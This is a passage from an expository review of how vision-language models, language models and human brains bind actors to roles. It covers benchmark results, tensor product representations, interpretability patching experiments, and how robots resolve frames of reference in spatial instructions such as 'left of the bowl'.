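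This table captures something about roles that a background can't. In "put on top", object 1 is the thing that moves and object 2 is the thing it lands on, whatever they look like. Changing the colours doesn't change the table, so the table meets the part of the two-sided criterion that concerns looks.

It fails the part about exchanging roles. If the hand puts the bowl on the cup instead of the cup on the bowl, the bowl becomes object 1 and the table comes out the same. The program has to track which cube is object 1 while it fills in the table, but the finished table doesn't contain that information. The numbers also stand for an order rather than a function, so object 1 is the knife in cutting but the object being pushed in pushing.

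Because left and right depend on the camera's position, Ziaeetabar and colleagues merged them, along with front and back, into a single relation, "around". The robot therefore can't use the table to distinguish a cup to the left of the bowl from one to its right. The table also leaves out the setting, the shape of the hand and where the person is looking, all of which people normally use to recognise an activity.

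### Picking the wrong person's action

*ActionLens* has 2,000 questions that require telling the actors apart. In the clips for these questions, a red box follows one person and a blue box follows another. The model has to choose, from four options, what the person in the blue box is doing. One option is always what the person in the red box is doing. This option is the "binding trap", where binding means linking each action to the person who performs it.

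One of the three wrong options is the trap, so a model that chose its wrong answers at random would pick the trap in 33.3% of its errors. Of the 16 models in this analysis, 13 exceeded that rate. The other three, all from the Qwen-VL family, were slightly below it.

*ActionLens* concludes that most models systematically select the wrong person's action, but this describes some models much better than others. LLaVA-Video-7B, the model that scored 34%, chose the trap in 51.9% of its errors, or about 34% of all its answers. It was about as likely to describe the wrong person's action as the right one's, as one would expect from a model that recognises some of the actions in a clip but can't link them to the people performing them. Qwen3.5-27B answered 67.7% correctly and chose the trap in about 15% of all its answers, so it usually links the action to the right person, though not reliably.

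The wording of the options also helps models answer. InternVL3.5-38B scored 43.3% on these questions without any video, compared with 65.5% with it. On a sample of 250 of these questions, people scored 92.4% and GPT-5.2, the best model tested on that sample, scored 76.0%.

The models may recognise the actions but be unable to tell whom the question is about. To examine this, the researchers identified the person with a box in the video, with the coordinates of that box, or with a phrase such as "second person from the left".

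| Model | Box | Coordinates | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.70% | 57.05% | 62.60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.95% | 51.35% | 59.45% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.45% | 49.75% | 59.80% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.65% | 39.45% | 52.70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.90% | 38.10% | 46.75% |

Every model did better with the phrase than with coordinates, and better still with the box. Having to work out who is "second from the left" therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, although part of the difference may arise because the phrase describes the middle of the clip, while the box follows the person throughout. The larger problem is that even when a coloured outline showed exactly whom to look at, the best of these models answered nearly a third of the questions wrongly.

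Phrases work less well than boxes for indicating who is meant, especially in scenes with more people. On questions about how two people interact, phrases scored 0.8 to 4.1 points lower than boxes in scenes with two people, and 8.1 to 13.1 points lower in scenes with four. This matters for robots because a person giving an instruction normally refers to an object, such as a cup, with a phrase rather than by drawing a box around it.

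### Aggressors and victims

People can easily tell the agent from the patient in an assault. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,683 short clips, most of which show one person attacking another, and 15,004 multiple-choice questions about them. Basic questions cover one thing, such as the action, the aggressor or the victim. Compound questions require two of these together, and detailed questions require all three. Across 17 model configurations, average accuracy was 44.11% on basic questions, 35.51% on compound ones and 27.29% on detailed ones. People answered 83.5% of a small sample correctly.

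That decline could come from mistakes about the individual parts of an event, because a compound answer is correct only if both parts are correct. Scores would fall even if a model had no special difficulty with binding, so the decline alone doesn't show that models recognise the parts but fail to put them together.

Baker and colleagues also looked at clips that had a basic question about the action and at least one about the aggressor or victim, and counted which answers were right.

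| | Participant right | Participant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action right | 16% | 17% |
| Action wrong | 26% | 41% |

Models got the participant right and the action wrong more often (26%) than they got the action right and the participant wrong (17%). If they recognised an activity from its sensory profile and then lost track of who did what, the second error should have been more common.

This is probably partly because the labels are so specific. The benchmark distinguishes 17 kinds of aggression, and punching, shoving and choking share much of their sensory profile. The profile may be enough to recognise a fight but not a shove. It can even lead a model to see a fight where there is none. When Qwen3-VL-8B judged whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate, it was right for 89.8% of the aggressive clips but only 40.9% of the others.

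A model can also pick the right participant without working out the roles, because some of the wrong options describe people from other clips and can be ruled out by checking who is visible. Models also tend to overuse the aggressor role, which they assigned to 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders. A model that takes the most conspicuous person to be the aggressor will often identify the aggressor by luck but get the victim wrong. In clips with questions about both, models identified only the aggressor in 28% of cases, only the victim in 19% and both in 22%.

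So the 26% is weak evidence that models encode roles, but it counts against the idea that naming an activity comes first and is the easy part. Models identified the participant correctly in 42% of cases and the action in 33%. If the two were independent, models would have got both right in about 14% of cases, which is close to the actual 16%. Getting one right apparently did little to help a model get the other right.

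Models can do better if they have to identify the roles first. Baker and colleagues wrote a prompt that told models to list the people, decide who was physically involved, work out who started it, and then name the action. Average accuracy across six models rose from 42.50% to 45.26%, although GPT-5.1 did slightly worse. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the detailed questions rose from 35.19% to 42.88%, so it could evidently extract more about the roles than its ordinary answers suggested.

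It is hard to tell from real footage how much a model represents beyond how an activity looks. Nobody can film the same assault again with the victim and aggressor swapped, so we can't rule out that the model's answers depend on who looks more threatening.

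## Binding participants to roles

Swapping the participants is much easier in a sentence than in real footage. For example, reordering the words of "dog bites man" gives "man bites dog", in which the dog is the victim. To tell these sentences apart, a network has to bind each participant to its role.

### Why adding up features loses the roles

Suppose that a network represents "dog" by the vector (1, 0) and "man" by the vector (0, 1). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, this gives

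dog + man = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

man + dog = (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The sum records who was involved but not who bit whom. Longer and more detailed vectors wouldn't help, because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. This code fails the first half of the two-sided criterion, since exchanging the roles leaves it unchanged. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) notes that some brain-imaging studies nevertheless model sentences as such sums, which can't distinguish "gold mountain" from "mountain gold".

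Vision has the same problem. A red square and a blue circle activate the same detectors as a blue square and a red circle, namely those for red, blue, square and circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes this point about the visual cortex, where different groups of neurons respond to colour, orientation and motion. Their activity alone doesn't specify which features belong to the same object.

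### Multiplying participants by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each role gets a vector too, and the network multiplies each participant by its role before adding anything up. Let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the participant's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a small matrix, with a row for each number in the participant's vector and a column for each number in the role's. Written row by row, the two sentences are

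dog bites man = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

man bites dog = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

The matrices differ, so the roles have survived the addition. To find out who fills a role, the network multiplies the matrix by that role's vector. For "man bites dog", the agent is

[[0, 1], [1, 0]] · (1, 0) = (0, 1) = man

and multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives (1, 0), the dog.

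This works because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. Write a for the agent role's vector, p for the patient role's vector and M for the matrix of "dog bites man". Then

M · a = (a · a) dog + (p · a) man

Here a · a is 1 and p · a is 0, so only the dog remains. If the role vectors overlap, p · a is no longer 0 and the answer includes some of the man. For example, if the patient role is (0.6, 0.8), p · a is 0.6. The matrix for "dog bites man" becomes [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], and asking for the agent gives (1, 0.6), which is the dog plus 0.6 of the man. The dog is still the closest match, but less noise can now produce the wrong answer. If the two roles had the same vector, the answer would be (1, 1), the plain sum again.

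The leak is removable as long as the role vectors point in different directions. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead of the agent role's own vector gives exactly (1, 0), because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. But this vector has length 1.25, so it amplifies any random noise in the matrix by the same factor. With an overlap of 0.95, the corresponding vector would amplify the noise by a factor of about 3.2.

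In the first example each role has its own column, but roles can also share columns. If the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6), both participants are spread over both columns, and the network can still recover each one perfectly.

The tensor product meets the second half of the two-sided criterion only if the vector for "dog" stays the same when the dog looks different. It shows that a network could store roles, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do anything similar.

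### Binding vectors in language models

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token. It updates these vectors in a series of layers, where components called attention heads add information from other tokens to a token's vector.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same tag, or binding ID, to a name and the country that goes with it:

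vector for the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

vector for the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

where b(k) and c(k) mark the k-th pair and don't depend on which name or country it contains. To answer the question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

The model adds the tags to the vectors rather than multiplying them. Each vector stays with its own token, so each sum contains one item and one tag. If the model added the vectors of all the names and countries together, the pairs would be lost, as the dog's role was.

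To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags inside LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta, without changing the text. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. If the tags bind people to countries, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

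| Change inside the model | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors on the countries | 98% | 100% |

This is strong evidence, because swapping either set of tags reverses the answers and swapping both restores them. The random vectors had the same length as the real differences, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

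The tags also seem fairly abstract. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy almost to chance (33%), and then inserted tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's tags. When they moved two tags close together, the model began to confuse the pairs, much as happens when role vectors overlap.

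The mechanism isn't universal. It was more reliable in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound items in another way. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the evidence that models retrieve items by their group's place in the order weakens as the text introduces more groups. It proposes two additional mechanisms, one that finds the right group by the word in the question and one that follows a pointer directly to the answer.

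These tags mark which items belong together, but roles require more than that. Alice and France share a tag, but the tag doesn't mark one as the agent and the other as the patient. In "dog bites man", the dog and the man would share a tag for the event, so the tag wouldn't show which one bites the other. The experiment makes it quite plausible that transformers can bind participants to roles, but it doesn't test whether they do.

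### Object indices in images

Vision-language models appear to use an object's position in the image as its tag, which *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) calls a position ID. In the study, the model Qwen2-VL-7B was shown pictures of coloured shapes, with a caption that left out one object for the model to fill in. At the end of the caption, the model's state reflected the missing object's position most clearly around layer 19. The object's colour and shape became clear only in later layers.

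To test whether the model uses an object's position, researchers copied part of its internal state from one run into another, a method called patching. Suppose a picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption mentions only the square. The model should name the colour of the unmentioned circle, "blue". In a second picture the shapes are swapped, so the unmentioned circle is on the left. If certain attention heads pass on a position, copying their output from the second run into the first should direct the model to the left of the first picture, where the square is, and push its answer towards "red". The heads that had this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21. If they had passed on the colour instead, the answer would have remained "blue", because the circle is blue in both pictures.

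In another intervention, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position information in two objects' keys, the vectors that help determine which part of the image an attention head draws on. They asked the model for the colour of one of the objects. Making the swap in layers 21 to 28 was 93 to 99% effective in getting the model to give the other object's colour.

They also linked these position IDs to binding errors. Models make more mistakes when several objects share colours or shapes, and the position IDs were weaker in such pictures. Replacing the weak position information with an average from pictures of more distinct objects recovered about half the lost accuracy.

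| Grid of objects | Distinct objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, position information replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

A position ID would let a robot distinguish the two identical bowls in LIBERO-Spatial. It is less suitable for an object that moves, since the object remains the same while its position changes.

Assouel and colleagues studied only one model and didn't establish where the position IDs come from. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, examined five models from three families. In each model, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors and passes them to a language model. The researchers used pictures of three coloured squares and exchanged the vectors for the left and right squares with those from another picture,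 chosen so that the colours in each place stayed the same and only the information about order changed. Exchanging only the squares' vectors didn't reliably change the answer, but also exchanging the vectors for the strips of background around them did. Much of the information about an object's position is therefore in the vectors for the background near it.

A tester might try to redirect a robot by replacing its state for the cup with its state for the bowl. If the tester replaces only the vectors for the cup's own patch, they might see no change and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent which object is the target.

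When Cui and colleagues removed the order information that came from the vision encoder, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. The language model had built its own, weaker version in its middle layers, this time at the squares themselves. In ordinary photographs, strengthening the encoder's information raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on questions about where objects were from 60% to 82%. It corrected 54.5% of the model's errors, compared with 13.1% when the researchers strengthened random directions. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose it on different photographs.

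Other work has extended the idea to time. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, find that models attach spatial IDs to the vectors for object words, and that video models have a similar ID for when something happens. In *Who Says What* (2026), researchers patched a different time ID into models that process video with sound, and the models selected the position ID associated with that time ID.

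Training can also improve binding. People are thought to avoid mixing up the features of different objects by attending to one object at a time, and a model can do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates in turn. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) found in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that fine-tuning models to point this way on new tasks eliminated their binding errors on those tasks.

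All this helps a model attach the red shirt to the person on the left and the blue shirt to the person on the right. The model still has to determine which of them is pushing, and none of these interventions swapped an agent with a patient.

### Who did what to whom in language models

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) directly tested agent and patient roles in four language models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). All four had learned only to predict words, without the later training on human ratings that chatbots receive.

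The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The researchers compared each with a passive sentence that keeps the roles, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and with an active one that reverses them, "the author saved the lawyer". For each sentence, they took the model's state at a single token where it can contain information from the whole sentence, usually the final full stop, and measured how similar the states were.

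In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was. Overall similarity followed grammatical form more than who saved whom. The 117 people who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence more similar to the original.

Overall similarity is a coarse measure, however. Tracking grammar helps a model predict the next word, and the model may use only a small part of its state for the roles, which the two-sided criterion allows.

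Denning and colleagues therefore looked for the roles in any part of the state. For the second experiment they wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones, and tested them on structures they hadn't seen in training. Guessing scores 50%, and most of the classifiers scored below 60%. The best one, which used a middle layer of GPT-2, scored between 32% and 99.5% depending on which structures were held out, so it didn't detect roles reliably.

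These low scores may be due as much to the classifier as to the models. The classifier received the difference between the two sentences' states. With the matrices for the dog and the man, that difference is zero if the sentences have the same roles. If the roles are reversed, it is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] or its negative, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear rule can't separate zero from both of these, because zero lies halfway between them. So unless the sentences come in a consistent order, even a perfect tensor product code could do badly on this test. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the states may contain the roles in a form that a linear classifier misses.

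The attention heads gave a clearer result. An attention head assigns weights that determine how much information each word takes from each of the others. The researchers tested this only in BERT, where the weights in several heads distinguished sentences with the same roles from sentences with the roles reversed. The best of the 144 heads scored 79%. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most sentence structures, whether the agent came early or late.

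Perhaps a role can influence which information moves between words even if the final token carries little information about that role. The researchers did not test whether altering the head changes BERT's predictions, so the result shows that the head tracks roles but not that the model relies on the head. They also caution that their findings may not extend to models trained differently, and all four models are old and small by current standards.

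### Role decoding in the brain

People know who bit whom, so their brains must encode it, but brain imaging detects the encoding only faintly. In 2015 Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned 25 people as they read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat", in both active and passive forms. They found two neighbouring regions in the temporal lobe, one carrying information about the agent and the other about the patient. They compared the regions to a computer's registers, which hold the current values of variables. Having a separate region for each role corresponds to giving each role its own column in the tensor product.

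Lalisse and Smolensky reanalysed the data to see whether the two roles have separate brain regions. They tried to identify one of the participants from the scan, choosing from four nouns. One method used patterns for that participant alone. For the second method, they also supplied the participant in the other role. If a region contained information only about agents, including the patient shouldn't help identify the agent.

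| Region | Agent, alone | Agent, patient included | Patient, alone | Patient, agent included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed agent region | 25.6% | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| Supposed patient region | 25.9% | 26.0% | 26.5% | 27.3% |

Guessing would score 25%. Including the other participant helped in every case, though often very little. Lalisse and Smolensky conclude that both regions hold information about both roles, in overlapping patterns.

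The evidence for this is thin. The analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The scanner also averages over many neurons at each point, so two roles can overlap in a scan while using different cells. When the researchers combined both regions and used the patterns for patients to identify agents, they were right 25.9% of the time, slightly but significantly above chance. Some of the signal may therefore indicate only that a dog was involved, regardless of its role.

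One can't compare these percentages directly with the 79% from BERT's attention head, because a scan is far noisier than a record of a network's exact state and the tasks have different chance levels. But just as a score of 27.3% doesn't show that the readers hardly knew who had chased whom, scores just under 60% from a language model's states don't show that it fails to track roles.

### Matching a sentence to a picture

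Early tests of binding in vision-language models examined the models' answers. Winoground, from 2022, asks a model to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words but reverse a relation. ARO, from 2023, tests whether a model scores a correct caption higher than one with a relation reversed or the words reordered. Critics soon pointed out that a model could judge some captions in such tests from the text alone, since a sentence in which grass eats a horse is probably false whatever the picture shows. This problem affects ARO more than Winoground. Each Winoground caption is true of one of the two pictures, so a model that always chooses the more likely caption will get half of the matches wrong.

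*ROLECUE* avoids the problem because a person in red is as likely to push a person in blue as the other way round. Besides its 192 pictures, it has sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, half of which mention the patient before the agent. In Japanese, for example, a sentence can begin with the man in blue and still mean that the man in red pushes him, because word endings or particles mark the roles. English uses the passive for this. A model that assumes whoever is mentioned first is the agent will get the patient-first sentences wrong.

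Each model takes three tests. In the first, it must identify who performs the action from the picture alone, and in the second, from the sentence alone. In the third, it gets both and must judge whether the sentence correctly describes who is acting in the picture. Each question appears twice, with the answer options reversed the second time, so that a preference for option A doesn't affect the score.

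Qwen3-VL-8B identified the agent in 99.0% of the pictures and in all the Japanese agent-first sentences, but it scored 63.3% when it had to compare a picture with one of these sentences (chance is 50%). Other small models had similar gaps.

| Model | Sentences | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish, patient first | 99.0% | 100% | 65.1% |
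| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Turkish, agent first | 99.4% | 100% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | German, agent first | 100% | 100% | 64.8% |

The figures for InternVL and LLaVA leave out chasing, which is hard to judge from a still picture. InternVL3.5-8B identified the chaser in only 6.2% of cases.

If a simple program compared Qwen3-VL-8B's separate answers about the picture and the Japanese sentence to see whether they name the same colour, it would be correct about 99% of the time. The model can therefore produce both pieces of information, but it often fails to use them together.

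Much of this failure comes from the models' tendency to accept sentences whether or not they are true. Half of the sentences are true of their pictures, but Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 84.1% of the Japanese agent-first ones. Given its accuracy, this means it accepted about 97% of the true sentences and 71% of the false ones. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4% of the true Japanese patient-first sentences and 90.3% of the false ones. LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted almost every sentence in several languages, and *ROLECUE* reports those results separately.

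For InternVL3.5-8B, the researchers examined the scores behind its yes and no answers. They used ten of the actions to choose how high the "yes" score had to be to count as a yes, then tested this threshold on the remaining action. Averaged over the actions, accuracy on the Japanese patient-first sentences rose from 54.5% to 87.8%, closing about three quarters of the gap. The scores evidently distinguished most true sentences from false ones, even though the model's answers didn't. Choosing the threshold required examples with known answers, so 87.8% doesn't fairly measure what the model can do unaided, but it suggests that binding was a smaller problem than the 54.5% implied.

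Instructions to pay attention to the roles didn't reliably help. One prompt warned that the word order might be unusual, and another told the model to identify the agent in the picture and in the sentence before comparing them. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the Japanese agent-first sentences fell from 62.5% to 55.2% with the warning and to 54.2% with the role-first prompt. On Turkish patient-first sentences, the warning raised its score from 62.5% to 65.1%, while the role-first prompt lowered it to 50.5%. A similar prompt had improved most models' answers on A³Bench. The results may differ because *ROLECUE* required the model to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't write down the two roles before comparing them.

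Some models failed at an earlier stage, understanding the sentence itself. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 6.8% when matching German patient-first sentences to pictures, far below chance, which suggests that it consistently took the first person mentioned to be the agent. It made the same mistake with the sentences alone, scoring 15.6%, so its failure with the pictures doesn't show that it has trouble combining pictures with text.

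The sentence-only tests provide weaker evidence than the others because they use at most 24 different sentences for each language and word order. They can also underestimate a model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.7% on English passives without a picture but did much better when matching them to pictures.

Larger models had far less difficulty. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in all six languages, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on patient-first sentences in every language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also generally did well. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 18.8% on German patient-first sentences.

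The researchers acknowledge gaps in the human checks on the pictures and sentences. Three recorded assessments agreed on the roles in each of the first 96 pictures. The other 96 have two submissions, but these are identical and have the same annotator ID, so they may well come from one person. Two people checked the sentences in each language, but the records don't show that they worked independently. All instructions were in English, and every picture is a generated scene of two people who look male.

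These gaps probably don't explain the low scores. If many of the pictures or sentences had the wrong roles, Qwen3-VL-32B could hardly have agreed with them almost every time. But its success is limited to still pictures of two people in differently coloured shirts, where binding roles is much easier than in a crowded scene.

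## Spatial instructions: target object, reference object and point of view

A picture can show who is pushing whom, but only the instruction "put the cup to the left of the bowl" makes the cup the target object. A robot following that instruction also has to work out whose left the speaker means, a problem that doesn't arise with pushing.

### From the sentence to the movement

*Modeling the Directionality of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, by Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle, summarises four processes that the psychologists Logan and Sadler proposed in 1996 to explain how people understand a spatial phrase. A person links the words to the target and reference objects, places a frame of reference on the reference object, aligns a map of the places that count as, for example, "left" with that frame, and judges how well the target object's position matches the map. The frame of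 reference is the point of view that determines what words such as "left" mean. A robot that has to put X to the left of Y needs some version of these processes, and it also has to move X.

| Step | What an observer sees if it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Find X | The arm picks up another object, and may place it perfectly |
| Find Y | X ends up to the left of something else, such as a plate |
| Choose a frame of reference | X ends up on the opposite side of Y, but only when the possible viewpoints disagree |
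| Compute the region | X ends up roughly to the left, but too far away or too far round to the front |
| Move X and leave Y in place | X is to the left of Y, but the robot moved Y |

The last error is easy to miss because the finished table looks right in a photograph. If the cup ends up on the wrong side of the bowl, the robot may have used its own left instead of the speaker's, or it may have taken "left" to mean "right". The speaker can find out which by standing beside the robot and repeating the instruction. The robot will now place the cup correctly if it was using its own left, but not if it takes "left" to mean "right".

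### Whose left?

Suppose a speaker tells a robot to "put the block to the left of the car". Seen from above, the speaker stands at (0, −5) and faces a toy car at (0, 0), which faces the speaker. For anything that faces in the direction (a, b), left is the direction (−b, a). The speaker faces (0, 1), so the point one unit left of the car is (−1, 0) from the speaker's point of view. The car faces (0, −1), so the point one unit to its own left is (+1, 0). The robot could therefore follow the instruction by putting the block on either side of the car.

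In *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996), the linguist Stephen Levinson distinguishes three frames of reference. An intrinsic frame takes its direction from a part of the reference object, such as the left side of a car, so the relation has only two members, the target object and the reference object. A relative frame adds a third, the viewpoint. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and west, which do not depend on the viewer or the car.

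To tell which frame a robot uses, one can move the speaker and turn the car. In this table, north is the direction the speaker first looks.

| Situation | Speaker's left of the car | Car's own left | West of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car faces the speaker | (−1, 0) | (+1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Car turns round | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Car as at first, speaker moves to (0, 5) and looks back | (+1, 0) | (+1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

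No single row separates all three frames, but each column has its own pattern. Whether a test separates the frames also depends on the word it uses. In English, "in front of the car" from a speaker's viewpoint usually means on the near side. When the car faces the speaker, its own front is also on the near side, so "in front of" can't distinguish the speaker's frame from the car's, but "left of" can. If the car turns round, the two frames give the same answer for "left of" and different answers for "in front of".

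Levinson shows that these frames can't be distinguished by whether the speaker is at the centre. "The ball is in front of me" is intrinsic, because the speaker is the reference object and the direction comes from the speaker's front. "To the right of the lamp, from your point of view" is relative, although the viewpoint is the listener's.

Some objects have no left side of their own. According to Levinson, English speakers mostly identify an object's front by how people use it. The front of a television is the side we watch, and the front of a car is the end that normally goes first. A plain round bowl has no such front, so "left of the bowl" depends on a viewpoint. If the speaker and the robot face each other across the table, the side on the speaker's left is on the robot's right.

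The frame also determines what follows from a sentence. From a single viewpoint, if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A. This inference fails in an intrinsic frame. If a second toy car is at (+1, 0), facing away from the speaker, each car is on the other's left. A robot that learned the single-viewpoint rule from cups and bowls would make mistakes with cars.

### How people and models choose a frame

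People don't all prefer the same frame. Levinson studied speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in a mountainous part of Mexico where the land falls roughly towards the north. Their language has no phrase for "to the left of", and they might ask for the "uphill" cup when there are two. In one experiment, people memorised a row of toy animals on a table, then turned round and rebuilt it on another table. On at least four of five trials, 95% of the Dutch participants kept the animals heading to the same side of their own bodies, while 75% of the Tzeltal speakers kept them heading in the same compass direction. Participants never had to describe the animals, so the difference extends beyond speech, but the experiment doesn't prove that language caused it.

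Levinson argues that people can't easily convert a memory from one frame of reference to another. A robot would have the same difficulty if it remembered that the block was to the left of the car but not where the speaker had stood, because it couldn't work out which side was meant.

Even speakers of the same language switch between points of view. In *Language, action, and perception*, Dobnik (2018) reports on pairs of people who typed messages to each other about mugs they saw from different positions. In the English conversations, 33% of the turns with a spatial description used the speaker's viewpoint, 29% used the listener's, and 25% used a frame of reference outside both people. Some used the viewpoint of a third figure in the scene. Once someone had used a frame, it was more likely to be used again over the next few turns. A robot that always takes "left" to mean the speaker's left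 will therefore often be wrong, and the preceding conversation is a better guide than any fixed rule.

Vision-language models seem to favour the camera's viewpoint. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (2026) discusses two benchmarks that test this, COMFORT and *FoREST* (2025). According to that paper, models do reasonably well when the viewer or camera fixes the direction, but they do much worse, and show strong biases towards particular directions, when the direction depends on which way an object or person in the picture is facing. In the toy-car example, such a model would probably find (−1, 0) fairly easily and struggle with (+1, 0).

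*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) reports that seven models correctly answered between 91.4% and 100% of questions such as "Is the object close to you as the speaker?" An object is equally close to the speaker whichever way anyone is facing, so a model could answer all these questions correctly and still choose the wrong side of the car. The study's conclusion that models have no difficulty with frames of reference outside words such as "this" and "that" is therefore too broad.

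### Where "left" begins and ends

Once the robot has a frame of reference, it needs to know which region the spatial word describes. Logan and Sadler proposed that each spatial word has its own template. *Grounding Language in Perception* describes this template as a rating of how well the word fits each position in a 7 × 7 grid around a reference point. "Left of" fits a cup directly to the left of the bowl very well, fits one on the diagonal less well, and doesn't fit one on the right.

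A grid around a point ignores the shape of the reference object. Suppose the object is a long box extending away from the speaker, represented by three points at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1). A cup stands at (−1, 1), level with the far end. The cup is exactly to the left of that end, but 45° off from the middle, so how well "left of the box" describes its position depends on which part of the box we measure from.

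In Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding spatial language in perception*, the answer is a compromise between the two. Their attentional vector-sum model draws an arrow vᵢ from every point i of the reference object to the target object and gives more weight to the points that receive more attention. Attention is greatest at a focus, here the point level with the cup, and the weight of point i is

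aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / (λσ))

where dᵢ is the distance from point i to the focus, σ is the distance from the focus to the cup, and λ controls how widely attention spreads. The model then adds up the weighted arrows,

direction = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

and measures the angle δ between this sum and exact left. Here σ is 1. If λ is also 1, the three weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, the sum is about (−1.50, 0.64), and δ is 23°. If the cup moves out to (−4, 1), attention spreads over more of the box. The angle becomes 11.8°, which is much closer to the 14.0° that one would measure from the middle.

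The rating falls in a straight line as the angle grows, and the model multiplies it by a second factor that is low if the target hasn't cleared the edge of the reference object:

rating = (intercept + slope · δ) · ½[1/(1 + exp(−ks)) + 1/(1 + exp(−s))]

Here s is how far the cup lies beyond the left edge, and k sets how sharply the first term rises at that edge. Regier and Carlson's main example is "above", and this is the same formula turned by 90° for a box with a straight edge. With an intercept of 1, a slope of −0.01 per degree and k = 10, the cup at (−1, 1) gets 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67.

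Kluth and colleagues fitted the model to people's ratings of 337 positions above ten different shapes. The typical error was below 8% of the rating scale, though the model has four adjustable parameters. They also built a version in which attention moves from the target object to the reference object instead of the reverse, and it fitted about as well. *Does direction matter?* (Kluth, Burigo and colleagues, 2019) again found neither version better. The model is therefore good evidence about which places people accept as "above" but doesn't establish the order in which they look at the two objects.

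Engineers have used the same calculation in machines. *Grounded Semantic Composition for Visual Scenes* (2011) describes a program that picks out objects from phrases like "the one behind it". The program divides the rating by the distance between the two objects, because people used only nearby objects as reference objects. The robot in *Self-Supervised Damage-Avoiding Manipulation Strategy Optimization via Mental Simulation* (2017) rates six relations for every ordered pair of objects, always from its own point of view.

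The order of the objects matters in such a program, since "cup left of bowl" and "bowl left of cup" get different ratings. But even perfect ratings don't determine which object to move. If the cup is on the wrong side of the bowl, moving either one past the other will produce a high rating.

### One arrangement, two descriptions

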